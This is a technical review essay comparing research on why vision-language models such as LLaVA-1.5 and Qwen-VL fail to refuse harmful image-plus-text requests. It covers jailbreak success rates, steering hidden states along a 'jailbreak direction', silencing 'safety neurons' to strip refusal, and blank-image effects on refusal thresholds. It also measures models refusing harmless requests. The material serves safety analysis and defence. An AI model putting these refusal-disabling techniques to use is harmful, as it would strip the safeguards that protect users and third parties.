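$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jailbroken}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jailbroken}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert}$$

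Both averages come from harmful inputs, so $d$ mostly describes a difference in behaviour and not a difference between harm and harmlessness. The jailbreak-related shift of an input is the part of its image-induced shift that lies along this direction:

$$s_{\text{jail}}(x) = \big(h(\text{text and image}) - h(\text{text})\big) \cdot d$$

As a share of the whole shift, it tended to be above 0.3 for jailbroken inputs and below 0.1 for harmless ones.

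The shift also depended on what the picture showed. As Wei and colleagues reduced the noise covering generated pictures, making the harmful scene clearer, both the jailbreak-related shift and the attack success rate rose. This counts against a simple version of detection failure, since a clearer picture should make the harm easier to detect.

They tested the direction $d$ in LLaVA-1.5-7B by adding and removing shifts in the hidden states, leaving the text and picture unchanged. They first pushed the hidden states along $d$ for harmful inputs that the model had refused. A push half the size of the shift typical of a successful jailbreak turned 67.7% of these inputs into jailbreaks, and a push one and a half times that size turned 80.1%. Pushes of the same size in a random direction turned at most 1.6% into jailbreaks. They then removed the jailbreak-related shift from HADES inputs that combined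 scenes and keywords. This cut the attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing a random component of the same size left it at 84.2%.

The interventions leave little doubt that the direction affects whether LLaVA refuses. They don't show that the model still registers the harm afterwards, because Wei and colleagues did not separately measure a harm signal before and after the push. The claim that the model recognises the harm depends on the clusters, the three-class probes and the warnings.

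### The corrections on the same test

Removing the jailbreak-related shift is also the basis of a defence, JRS-Rem. It changes the hidden state at the last input token, as the model picks the first token of its answer:

$$\hat{h} = h - s_{\text{jail}}(x)\, d$$

It does so only if the jailbreak-related shift is more than a fifth as long as the whole shift, so it leaves most harmless inputs unchanged. Wei and colleagues compared it with ShiftDC and CMRM on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attack success rates below are for explicit requests from HADES with generated scenes. The other columns show scores on tests of general ability, where higher is better.

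| Correction | Attack success rate | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 73.8% | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 67.2% | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.2% | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

JRS-Rem stopped far more attacks with almost no loss of ability. However, the older methods did worse here than in their developers' tests. Zou and colleagues had found no loss on MME when they applied ShiftDC to the same model, and Liu and colleagues had reported a loss of about two points on ScienceQA for CMRM, compared with 19 here. Some of the difference probably comes from how Wei and colleagues implemented the older methods. The ability tests also contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't measure whether JRS-Rem makes the model refuse those too.

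JRS-Rem gained only a small advantage on HADES by taking its jailbreak direction from other HADES requests, whereas ShiftDC's direction came from MM-SafetyBench. On HADES inputs with scenes and keywords, JRS-Rem's attack success rate was 12.4% with its original direction and 13.2% with one from MM-SafetyBench. On MM-SafetyBench itself, with generated scenes, ShiftDC cut the rate from 80.6% to 44.3%, while JRS-Rem cut it to 12.6%.

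ShiftDC's weak result on HADES doesn't refute the view that the model fails to detect the harm. ShiftDC is designed to restore a harm signal that is lost when content moves from text into an image, and the text of these requests still states the harm. JRS-Rem, by contrast, learns directly from cases where the model refused or answered an input with an image.

JRS-Rem again beat ShiftDC on implicit harm in all three models, although its direction came from explicit requests. On the implicit version of HADES, the attack success rate of LLaVA fell from 67.0% to 60.4% with ShiftDC and to 35.3% with JRS-Rem. The same failure to refuse therefore probably explains part of the problem with implicit harm. But with JRS-Rem, more attacks still succeeded for implicit harm than for explicit harm in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. In LLaVA on HADES, the rate was 35.3% for implicit harm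 and 12.4% for explicit harm with the same kind of picture. This would make sense if the models had failed to recognise some of the implicit harm at all, since correcting the refusal step can't help with harm they don't recognise.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the studies comes from whether the harm is in the text or the picture. When the text includes "hack into personal devices", the model can recognise the harm from the words, as it does without a picture. If the text only asks it to "perform this activity", the model has to work out the harm from the picture and connect it with the request. A model could easily do the first and fail at the second, so the studies' findings could each be correct for the inputs they tested.

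The studies also measured different things. Zou and colleagues compute their safety-relevant shift by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so it mixes harm with refusal, as the ordinary refusal direction does. A harmful input may therefore move towards the safe side only because the refusal signal has weakened, even if the model still recognises the harm. Both studies read the last input token, where hidden states in text models group by refusal more than by harm. Neither looked for a separate harmfulness direction at the end of the request, which could have distinguished the two explanations.

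This ambiguity weakens the finding that text-trained probes labelled 70% of unsafe inputs as safe. It has less effect on the 65% accuracy of the probes trained on inputs with pictures, because those probes could have used any linear signal of harm at that position and still found little.

The near-perfect probes on the other side have a more serious problem with their data. According to the appendix of Wei and colleagues' paper, all 3,000 harmless inputs came from LLaVA-Instruct, while all the harmful ones came from HADES and MM-SafetyBench. LLaVA-Instruct consists of questions about everyday photographs. The harmful inputs contain generated scenes or pictures of words, and many ask for instructions. Both a probe and the first principal component could separate the two sets by the type of picture or the style of the request, without detecting harm. The separation is therefore weak evidence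 that the model recognised harm.

Zou and colleagues also drew on LLaVA-Instruct and MM-SafetyBench, but their probes did poorly. They made versions of the harmless inputs with text in the picture, to match the formats of the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues don't describe doing this. They also trained on many more examples, and every harmful request in their data contained harmful words. Any of these differences could have raised their scores. A cleaner test would use the same kinds of picture and similar phrasing for harmful and harmless requests.

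The separation between refused and jailbroken inputs is more trustworthy, because both groups came from the same benchmarks. However, a request's subject could still predict its group. Wei and colleagues used all 13 categories of MM-SafetyBench, including the five on politics and professional advice that Zou and colleagues left out because models tend to answer those requests even without a picture. LLaVA gave financial advice in 97% of text-only cases. The jailbroken group probably contained many such requests, and it is doubtful that a model which gives financial advice has recognised harm and overridden it. But the jailbreak direction doesn't seem to depend on the subject. When Wei and colleagues learned it from one HADES category, such as self-harm, it reduced attacks in the other four about as well as the original direction did.

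The two groups even classified some answers in opposite ways. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a long list of words or phrases, including "illegal", "harmful" and "important to note". By that rule, the hacking instructions that end with a reminder about the law are a refusal, while Wei and colleagues count them as a jailbreak in which the model showed that it recognised the harm. Zou and colleagues would therefore have excluded the answers that best support Wei and colleagues' explanation from their set of successful attacks.

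The evidence that models recognise harm is fairly good when the harm is explicit. The harmful words are still in the input, some answers warn about the specific danger, and changing one direction in the model's activations switches refusal on and off. When the harm is implicit, it remains plausible that these models fail to refuse partly because they don't detect it, since probes perform poorly and the models give wrong answers when asked about harm.

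Work on later models suggests that the hidden states can hold more information about harmful pictures than Zou and colleagues found. D'Incà and colleagues' correction for Gemma 3, which subtracts the average hidden state for randomly coloured images, also made safe and unsafe images easier to tell apart in Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5. They asked the models only for a caption, so any harm was in the picture. Subtracting the same vector from every input can't add information about harm, so the difference between safe and unsafe images must already have been present, but small compared with a component that all the images shared.

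Images don't make every model's hidden states look safer, since in Gemma 3 the shared component pointed towards refusal. A drop in refusals also doesn't have to mean that a model has become worse at telling harmful from harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image cut one version of LLaVA-1.5's refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%, but its refusals separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before.

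Both kinds of failure also occur in models' stated judgments. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested multimodal assistants that work from a first-person view, and used separate questions to check whether they understood the harm in a request. The assistants refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest, so understanding was neither necessary nor sufficient for refusal. Asked for help secretly recording someone, Gemini correctly described the intent, the target and the loss of privacy, but still suggested places to hide the camera. Qwen2.5-Omni also gave a harmful answer, but failed the questions about harm. Baichuan refused briefly, then judged the request harmless.

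The main hidden-state evidence in this dispute comes from small, older models such as LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023. Newer models refuse explicit harm far more reliably. On HADES requests with scenes and keywords, Wei and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. They found that JRS-Rem lowered the rates for the Qwen models further, but they did not repeat the cluster and probe analyses on those models. It is therefore unknown whether the few remaining failures in such models leave the same internal traces. Li and colleagues found that when only the image was harmful, nine of ten newer models refused fewer than 26% of the questions, although many of those questions may not have called for a refusal.

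## Why can a blank image change whether a model refuses?

A blank image contains nothing harmful, so if attaching one changes how often a model refuses, the content of the picture can't be the reason. Liu and colleagues found that a blank image weakened refusal in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they tested only malicious requests, so they couldn't tell whether the model had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or less willing to refuse in general. Zhang and colleagues tested harmless requests as well, and found that a blank image mainly changes how willing models are to refuse.

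The researchers tested 17 open vision-language models, five of them with reasoning mode both off and on, for 22 settings in total. The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too readily. 655 requests were harmful, and 1,319 were harmless but sounded risky, such as a question about inventing a convincing online persona for a prank. None of the requests mentioned an image. Each model received every request once as text alone and once with a plain white image, and a separate model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

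Adding a blank image made some models refuse far more often and others far less. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests as text and 74.1% with the image. With its reasoning mode off, MiMo-VL-7B, an open model from Xiaomi, refused 93.9% of the harmful requests as text and 69.6% with the image. In all 14 settings where the refusal rate changed clearly for both harmful and harmless requests, the two rates moved in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore dispute Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the answers contained anything harmful, so the drop in refusals may overstate what an attacker would gain.

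### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* gives the example of a person in a dark room who presses a button whenever a faint light appears. If the experimenter starts fining the person for each missed light, they catch more of the real lights but also press more often when there is no light, so they have not become any better at detecting it.

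For refusal, suppose that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold $t$. Suppose also that the evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $\mu_1$ for harmful requests and on $\mu_0$ for harmless ones. The share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $H$, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, $F$, are then

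$$H = \Phi(\mu_1 - t), \qquad F = \Phi(\mu_0 - t)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $z$ for the inverse of $\Phi$, the two refusal rates give two separate quantities:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big) = t - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between harmful and harmless requests. The refusal threshold $c$ is measured from the midpoint between them, and a model with a higher $c$ refuses less. At $c = 0$, a model answers harmful requests as often as it refuses harmless ones.

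The clearest example is Clean, a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) made it by retraining the model without the samples that a classifier had flagged as harmful.

| LLaVA Clean | $H$ | $z(H)$ | $F$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 61.8% | 0.30 | 20.9% | −0.81 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Blank image | 29.3% | −0.54 | 4.8% | −1.66 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

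With the image, the model's refusals fell by more than half for harmful requests and by about three quarters for harmless ones. The threshold rose, but $d'$ stayed the same. If the model had still refused 20.9% of the harmless requests, $d'$ would have dropped to 0.27. Someone who tested only harmful requests would miss the fall in refusals of harmless requests and could easily conclude that the image had hidden the harm.

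Across all the models, the threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The result does not depend much on the choice of judge. With a second judge model, the shift was clear in 18 settings, and its direction was the same wherever it was clear under both judges.

Zhang and colleagues found that sensitivity ($d'$) decreased in 8 settings, increased in 3 and showed no clear change in 11. The largest decrease was in Pixtral-12B, an open model from the French company Mistral, where $d'$ fell from 1.76 to 1.01. Its refusal rate fell from 48.2% to 23.8% for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones, from 3.6% to 4.2%. This is roughly what one would expect if the image made harm harder to detect. MiMo-VL with reasoning on also refused fewer harmful requests with the image, and fewer harmless ones, but its $d'$ rose from 2.06 to 2.42.

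Instructions have a similar effect in text models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the same two measures to 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. The average $c$ was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompts for every model. The effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. An attached image may therefore work somewhat like a change of instructions, even though the model hasn't been told to be more or less careful.

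Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, earlier drew a similar distinction between defences for LLaVA-1.5. Safety reminders in the system prompt made the model more inclined to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Rewriting the input, for example by adding an image caption, widened the gap between its inclination to refuse harmful requests and its inclination to refuse harmless ones. A defence that only lowers the threshold for refusal could undo the effect of a blank image on LLaVA Clean, but it would not help with harm that the model fails to detect.

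### An image or just more input?

A blank image also makes the input longer, and an all-white picture is an unusual input. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with photographs, with images of other sizes and with extra text.

Photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Across the 22 settings, the threshold shift from a single everyday photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the blank image, and the two shifts were almost equal in average size. With twenty different photographs, the correlation was 0.93. Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct was one of a few exceptions. The blank image made it much stricter (a shift of 0.64), but the twenty photographs made it only slightly stricter (0.12).

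The size and number of images mattered even less. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller and larger blank images and sets of four small ones, which took up between 194 and 4,160 tokens. They ran this test in 15 of the settings with a clear shift, and no image reversed the shift in any of them. Where they could use an image smaller than the standard one, it usually produced at least 77% of the standard shift.

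In 11 of the 15 settings, neutral filler text with the same number of tokens as the image either moved the threshold far less than the image did or moved it in the opposite direction. In the other four, which include Gemma 3 and MiMo-VL with reasoning off, the filler's effect was about as large as the image's or larger, so the shift may come from the length of the input.

Yin and colleagues found a related pattern in hidden states. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average shifts caused by harmless and jailbreak images pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.95), and the similarity was at least 0.75 across all five models they tested. They conclude that most of the shift reflects the presence of an image, while the image's content affects how far the hidden state moves. In LLaVA, jailbreak images moved it further than harmless ones.

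None of this explains why a blank image makes some models stricter and others looser, and Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation. Two comparisons suggest that training matters more than architecture. With the image, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, while the reasoning version became looser. Of the two versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA Clean became looser and LLaVA Mixed became stricter. LLaVA Mixed, whose training included a safety dataset that Zong and colleagues built, refused 56.8% of harmless requests as text and 71.9% with a blank image.

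The safety dataset may explain the difference between the two. All of its about 3,000 examples include images, and about two thirds pair a harmful image with an explanation of why it is harmful, or a harmless image with a harmful instruction. A model trained on this dataset could learn to treat the presence of an image as a reason for caution. This is a guess, since nobody has tested whether a different mix of examples would reverse the effect.

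### Four tests inside the models

Refusal rates alone can't show whether the blank image raised LLaVA Clean's threshold for refusing or made every request look less harmful to the model. In the formula for $c$, raising the threshold $t$ by 0.85 has exactly the same effect as lowering $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ by 0.85 each. Either change would produce the refusal rates in the table and leave $d'$ at 1.1.

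Researchers who study human perception have the same problem. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, 2019) describes a friend who says that a level canvas tilts up at the right. She may see a tilt, or she may prefer to say "up" when she is unsure. To separate these explanations, the researchers asked people to judge the tilt of patterns under two sets of instructions that reversed which answer went with which tilt. A bias that stayed with the same answer after the reversal came from the decision, and one that stayed with the same tilt came from perception. Of 32 people, 30 had a bias in perception and 15 had one in the decision, so a shift that looks like a preference can easily begin in perception.

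Zhang and colleagues looked inside the models instead. Their first test needed no measurement because it relied on the order of the inputs. In 19 of the 22 settings, the image came after the request, so it could not change the request's hidden states. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of those 19. In these cases, the image must have acted later, through its own tokens, the template tokens that follow, or the answer.

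Next, they cut the connection between the image and everything after it. Attention blocking is a method from research on text models that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended to models that take images. In an attention layer, position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{n} \,+\, M_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{n} \,+\, M_{im}}}$$

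$q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $n$ that the layer computes from the two hidden states. The mask $M_{ij}$ is normally 0 for earlier positions and $-\infty$ for later ones, which gives the later ones a weight of zero. To block the image, the researchers also set $M_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ whenever $j$ is an image token and $i$ is a position after the image. The image stays in the input, but no later position receives information from it.

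The table shows refusal rates in the five models they tested. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL, they used only 100 harmless requests.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |
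| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |

Blocking attention moved the refusal rate back towards the text-only rate in every model, although the change in Kimi-VL was too small to be sure of with 100 requests. A further test on Qwen3-VL-8B blocked attention in a quarter of the layers at a time. Each of the first three quarters contributed to the effect, but blocking the last quarter (nine layers) made no clear difference, apparently because the image had already influenced the later tokens by then.

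With the image blocked, MiMo-VL refused more harmless requests than it did with text alone. Its image came after the request, so nothing from the blocked image could reach the answer, and the extra refusals must have another cause. The image tokens still push later tokens to higher position numbers, and the block itself may disturb the model. Zhang and colleagues had no control that could separate these possible causes.

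The third test used the refusal direction that Zhao and colleagues read at the last input token. For each model, Zhang and colleagues measured how a request's score on this direction related to refusal without an image. They then used this relation and the scores with an image to predict how much adding the image would change refusal of harmless requests.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the scores predicted a rise of 15.4 percentage points, a little over half of the actual rise of 27.6. In LLaVA Clean, they predicted a fall of 13.3 points, most of the actual 16.6. In MiMo-VL, they predicted the right direction but about twice the actual change (50.8 points against 23.7), so the relationship between score and refusal in text did not hold well for inputs with images. In these three models, the image changed the refusal signal before the model wrote its first word.

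In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, the signal barely changed, although refusal of harmless requests rose by 19.0 and 15.2 points. The result for Kimi-VL is surprising because, with text alone, the same signal predicted its refusals with an AUROC of 0.94. In Kimi-VL, the image may affect refusal through a different direction, since text models have several refusal directions, or the refusal may be determined only after the model has begun to answer.

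In the last test, Zhang and colleagues intervened on Qwen3-VL-8B. They computed the average shift that an image causes in the hidden state at the last input token, halfway through the layers. They then added this shift to requests without an image and subtracted it from requests with one, at that position only. As a control, they used a shift of the same size in a random direction.

| Qwen3-VL-8B, 100 harmless requests | Refusals | Change |
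|---|---|---|
| Text only | 44 | |
| Text only, image's shift added | 65 | +21 |
| Text only, random direction added | 39 | −5 |
| Blank image | 81 | |
| Blank image, image's shift removed | 64 | −17 |
| Blank image, random direction removed | 79 | −2 |

The blank image added 37 refusals, so changing one hidden state reproduced or removed about half of its effect. The test could not be useful for harmful requests, because the model refused 97 of 100 with or without the image.

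### A change in the decision

For models that receive the image after the request, these results are good evidence that the image affects the decision to refuse, not how the model reads the request. The most informative case for harmful requests is MiMo-VL with reasoning off, where adding the image lowered the refusal rate by 24 percentage points. The model therefore answered at least 24% of the harmful requests with the image but refused the same requests as text. The hidden states at the request tokens were the same both times, so any sign of harm they contained when the model refused was still there when it answered.

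This is close to a model recognising harm but not refusing it. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction is also read at the end of the request, so a blank image placed later cannot change a request's score on it. However, Zhang and colleagues did not measure that score in any model, so their argument shows only that the image leaves it unchanged, and it may have been low from the start.

The same reasoning shows that a lower $d'$ is weak evidence of detection failure. $d'$ measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and this separation can worsen even when the model's internal representations of the requests stay the same. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the blank image cut $d'$ from 1.86 to 1.39 but left the hidden states of every request unchanged.

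Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the image changes the model's judgment of harm. The caution is sensible, because the model could reach a new judgment after the last word of the request, at the template tokens, which can draw on both the request and the image. The intervention on Qwen3-VL-8B doesn't rule this out. It changed the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which may hold information about harm as well as refusal, so the added shift could have made harmless requests look harmful to the model. The reply inversion task of Zhao and colleagues, in which "No" is the right answer for a harmless request, could be used to check this. It works much like the reversed instructions in the experiment on tilt.

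### When the image comes first

In the two LLaVA models and Pixtral, the image comes before the request. The model processes every word of the request with the image already in its context, so the image can change the request's hidden states.

Information from the image reaches those words in LLaVA models. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues gave four of them questions about photographs, such as whether a door was made of wood or metal, and blocked attention between different parts of the input. They found that the lower layers pass general information about the whole image to the tokens of the question. The middle layers then add details of the objects the question is about, and the higher layers carry the combined information to the last position, where the answer begins. A blank image contains no objects, but information that an image is present could reach the words of a request by the same route.

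The form of attention blocking that Zhang and colleagues used can't show whether the image changes how these models read the request or acts directly on the final decision. When the image comes first, the block cuts off both the request and the end of the prompt from the image, so refusal could return in either case.

The results for LLaVA Clean are also uneven: blocking restored about four fifths of the lost refusals for harmful requests, but less than a third for harmless ones. The refusal rates imply that $d'$ rose from about 1.1 to nearly 1.5, so the block improved the separation between harmful and harmless requests as well as moving the threshold back. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the remaining shift.

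The position of the image made little difference in Qwen3-VL-8B. Refusal of harmless requests rose by 29.6 percentage points when the image came first and by 27.6 when it came last. The image may therefore work through the same mechanism in both positions, but different mechanisms could also produce similar increases. This model also became stricter, whereas LLaVA Clean became looser.

LLaVA Clean best fits a pure change of threshold, but the image might still have made every request look less harmful to the model. Pixtral's refusals give the strongest hint of a detection failure, but the researchers did not include it among the five models they examined internally. Preventing only the request tokens from attending to the image, and then only the tokens after the request, would separate the two routes. Measuring activations along the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, with and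 without the image, would show whether the image had changed the model's internal representation of harm.

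## Does it matter whether the harm is in the words, the picture or the combination?

Where the harm lies matters a good deal. Recent open vision-language models refuse most harmful requests written as words, even when the words appear inside an image. They refuse less often when a picture depicts the harm without spelling it out, and they often miss harm that arises only from combining a harmless picture with a harmless request.

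Li and colleagues made the fullest comparison of words and pictures, testing ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They started with 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. They then used three kinds of text prompt: the harmful request, an unrelated harmless one, and a neutral one asking the model to list the steps of the activity in the image. They combined each with eight image conditions: no image, a blank one, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of the harmful scene, and the harmful request written in plain type, in handwriting or as a poster. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

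The table shows refusal rates in per cent. "Rendered text" means an image of the harmful request in plain type.

| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, rendered text | Harmless request, ordinary photo | Harmless request, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 18.4 | 18.6 |
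| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 | 37.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 | 17.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 8.8 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
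| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

When the text stated the harm, adding a harmful picture made little difference to most models. Refusal rates averaged 93% without the picture and 91% with it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception. In about half the cases where the picture turned a refusal into an answer, the model mentioned the image before complying.

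With the neutral request, the models refused an average of 65% of harmful pictures and 88% of harmful text rendered as images. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 57.8% of the pictures and 89.2% of the rendered text. Both kinds of image reach the backbone as visual tokens, so passing through the vision encoder does not by itself prevent refusal. Li and colleagues infer that the models read the words in the image, which then trigger the safety mechanism for text.

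Missing information could also explain some of the gap between 65% and 88%, because a scene can leave unclear what the user wants. Wei and colleagues raised this objection to tests of implicit harm. The results for harmless requests are even harder to interpret, since a model can detect a weapon in a photograph and still be right to answer an unrelated question. In five models, replacing an ordinary photograph with the harmful picture changed the refusal rate by less than two percentage points. The difference was large only in Qwen3-VL-32B (24.8% against 8.8%).

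Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text. Zhang and colleagues dispute this because adding a blank image can be enough to change whether a model refuses. The choice of requests also favours Li and colleagues' conclusion, since nearly all the models already refused these requests without an image.

### Searching for safety neurons

Li and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce these refusals. They searched roughly a million neurons per model, where a neuron is a single number that a layer computes.

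They first used their linear probes for active refusal to narrow down the neurons. They kept a neuron if its value differed unusually strongly between harmful requests that the model refused and safe ones that it answered. This left about 2,000 neurons per model, and they ran a causal test on the 500 strongest.

In that test, the researchers replaced one neuron's value on a harmful request with its average value on safe requests. Everything else in the model stayed the same, so only this neuron behaved as if the request were safe. They measured how far the probability of opening with a refusal fell, averaged the fall over 250 harmful requests, and compared it with the effect of patching 300 control neurons:

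$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average fall for neuron $n$, and $\mu_{\text{control}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for the controls. A neuron counted as a safety neuron if its effect was too large to attribute to chance after correcting for the number of neurons tested.

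A single search misses some of these neurons, because others can take over when one fails. The researchers therefore held the neurons they had already found at their safe averages and repeated the whole search, for up to three rounds. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

For text, the search found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, with an average of 88, or about 0.01% of the total. Silencing them cut refusal of directly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points across all eight image conditions. The effect varied widely. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate fell from 93% to 6%, while Qwen3.5-9B still refused 90%. General ability hardly changed in the models the researchers tested for it.

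Some of these neurons control how the model words a refusal more than whether it refuses. On a separate set of harmful questions, silencing them in Qwen3.5-9B removed stock refusal phrases from 30.5% of the answers, but the refusal rate as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 7.5 percentage points.

The search for visual safety neurons used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe images, each paired with the same neutral request. It found between 0 and 9 neurons per model. Silencing them reduced refusal by 3 to 40 points on similar images. On images from other sources, refusal fell by at most 6.3 points and rose slightly in some models. One dataset supplied more than four fifths of the harmful images, so these neurons may respond to features of that dataset rather than to harm.

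The text neurons also contribute to refusing harmful pictures. When a harmful picture was paired with the neutral request, silencing these neurons lowered the average refusal rate from 65% to 46%. The harm was only in the picture, so at least some information about the picture must have reached the neurons that drive refusal of text. Most of the remaining refusals presumably depend on something the search did not find.

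### Diffuse does not mean absent

Li and colleagues call visual safety "diffuse", meaning that it is not concentrated in a few neurons. A model can therefore have visual safety even if a search finds no visual safety neurons. The search found none in Gemma-4-31B, yet the model refused more than 90% of the harmful images used in the search, so something in it must distinguish those images from the safe ones.

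Testing neurons one at a time can easily miss a signal spread across many of them. If 1,000 neurons each raised the chance of refusal by 0.05 percentage points, none would stand out from the controls, but together they could raise it by 50 points. A linear probe could still detect such a signal because it adds up thousands of numbers. This fits D'Incà and colleagues' finding that safe and unsafe images become easier to separate once the component common to all images is removed.

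In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, by contrast, finding no visual neurons does not show how the model represents harm. The model refused only 5.7% of the harmful images, so there was almost no refusal to trace.

Li and colleagues also compared whole directions in hidden-state space. They found the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs at one layer, then ablated different numbers of them together. If a few directions carry most of the signal, removing more should make little difference. They conclude that text safety needs about 5 directions and visual safety at least 50. The table shows the change in refusal rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points, with random directions as a control.

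| Directions removed | Text | Random, text | Images | Random, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

These numbers are weaker evidence for the contrast than the neuron counts are. Removing text directions barely affected refusal, so the levelling-off after five directions may only mean that this intervention was too weak. For images, removing random directions also had a large effect. After subtracting that effect, 5 directions account for 22 points and 50 directions for 28, so most of the remaining effect comes from the first five.

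The results for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking are better evidence that text safety is concentrated in a few directions, since removing 5 text directions cut refusal by 48 points and removing 50 cut it by 52. The evidence for images comes from only four models, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra dimensions encode visual safety or visual information in general.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

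A picture of a bomb is alarming by itself, but a model can recognise other harms only by relating the picture to the request. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but dangerous if the food is spoiled. Asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless.

Leading commercial models miss many harms that arise only when pictures are combined. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests sets of individually harmless pictures that convey something harmful together. When the pictures were joined into one image, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 71% of the harmful sets, Claude Opus 4.6 64% and GPT-5.4 59%. Four commercial moderation tools caught between 10% and 30%.

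To find out whether hidden states register combined harm, researchers need inputs that a probe can't classify from the picture or the text alone. Many benchmarks don't meet this condition. One is MSSBench, which pairs the same request with a safe and an unsafe scene. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) found that the unsafe photographs in its chat portion tend to be larger. A rule that calls an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time, which matches or beats six of the seven commercial models they tested.

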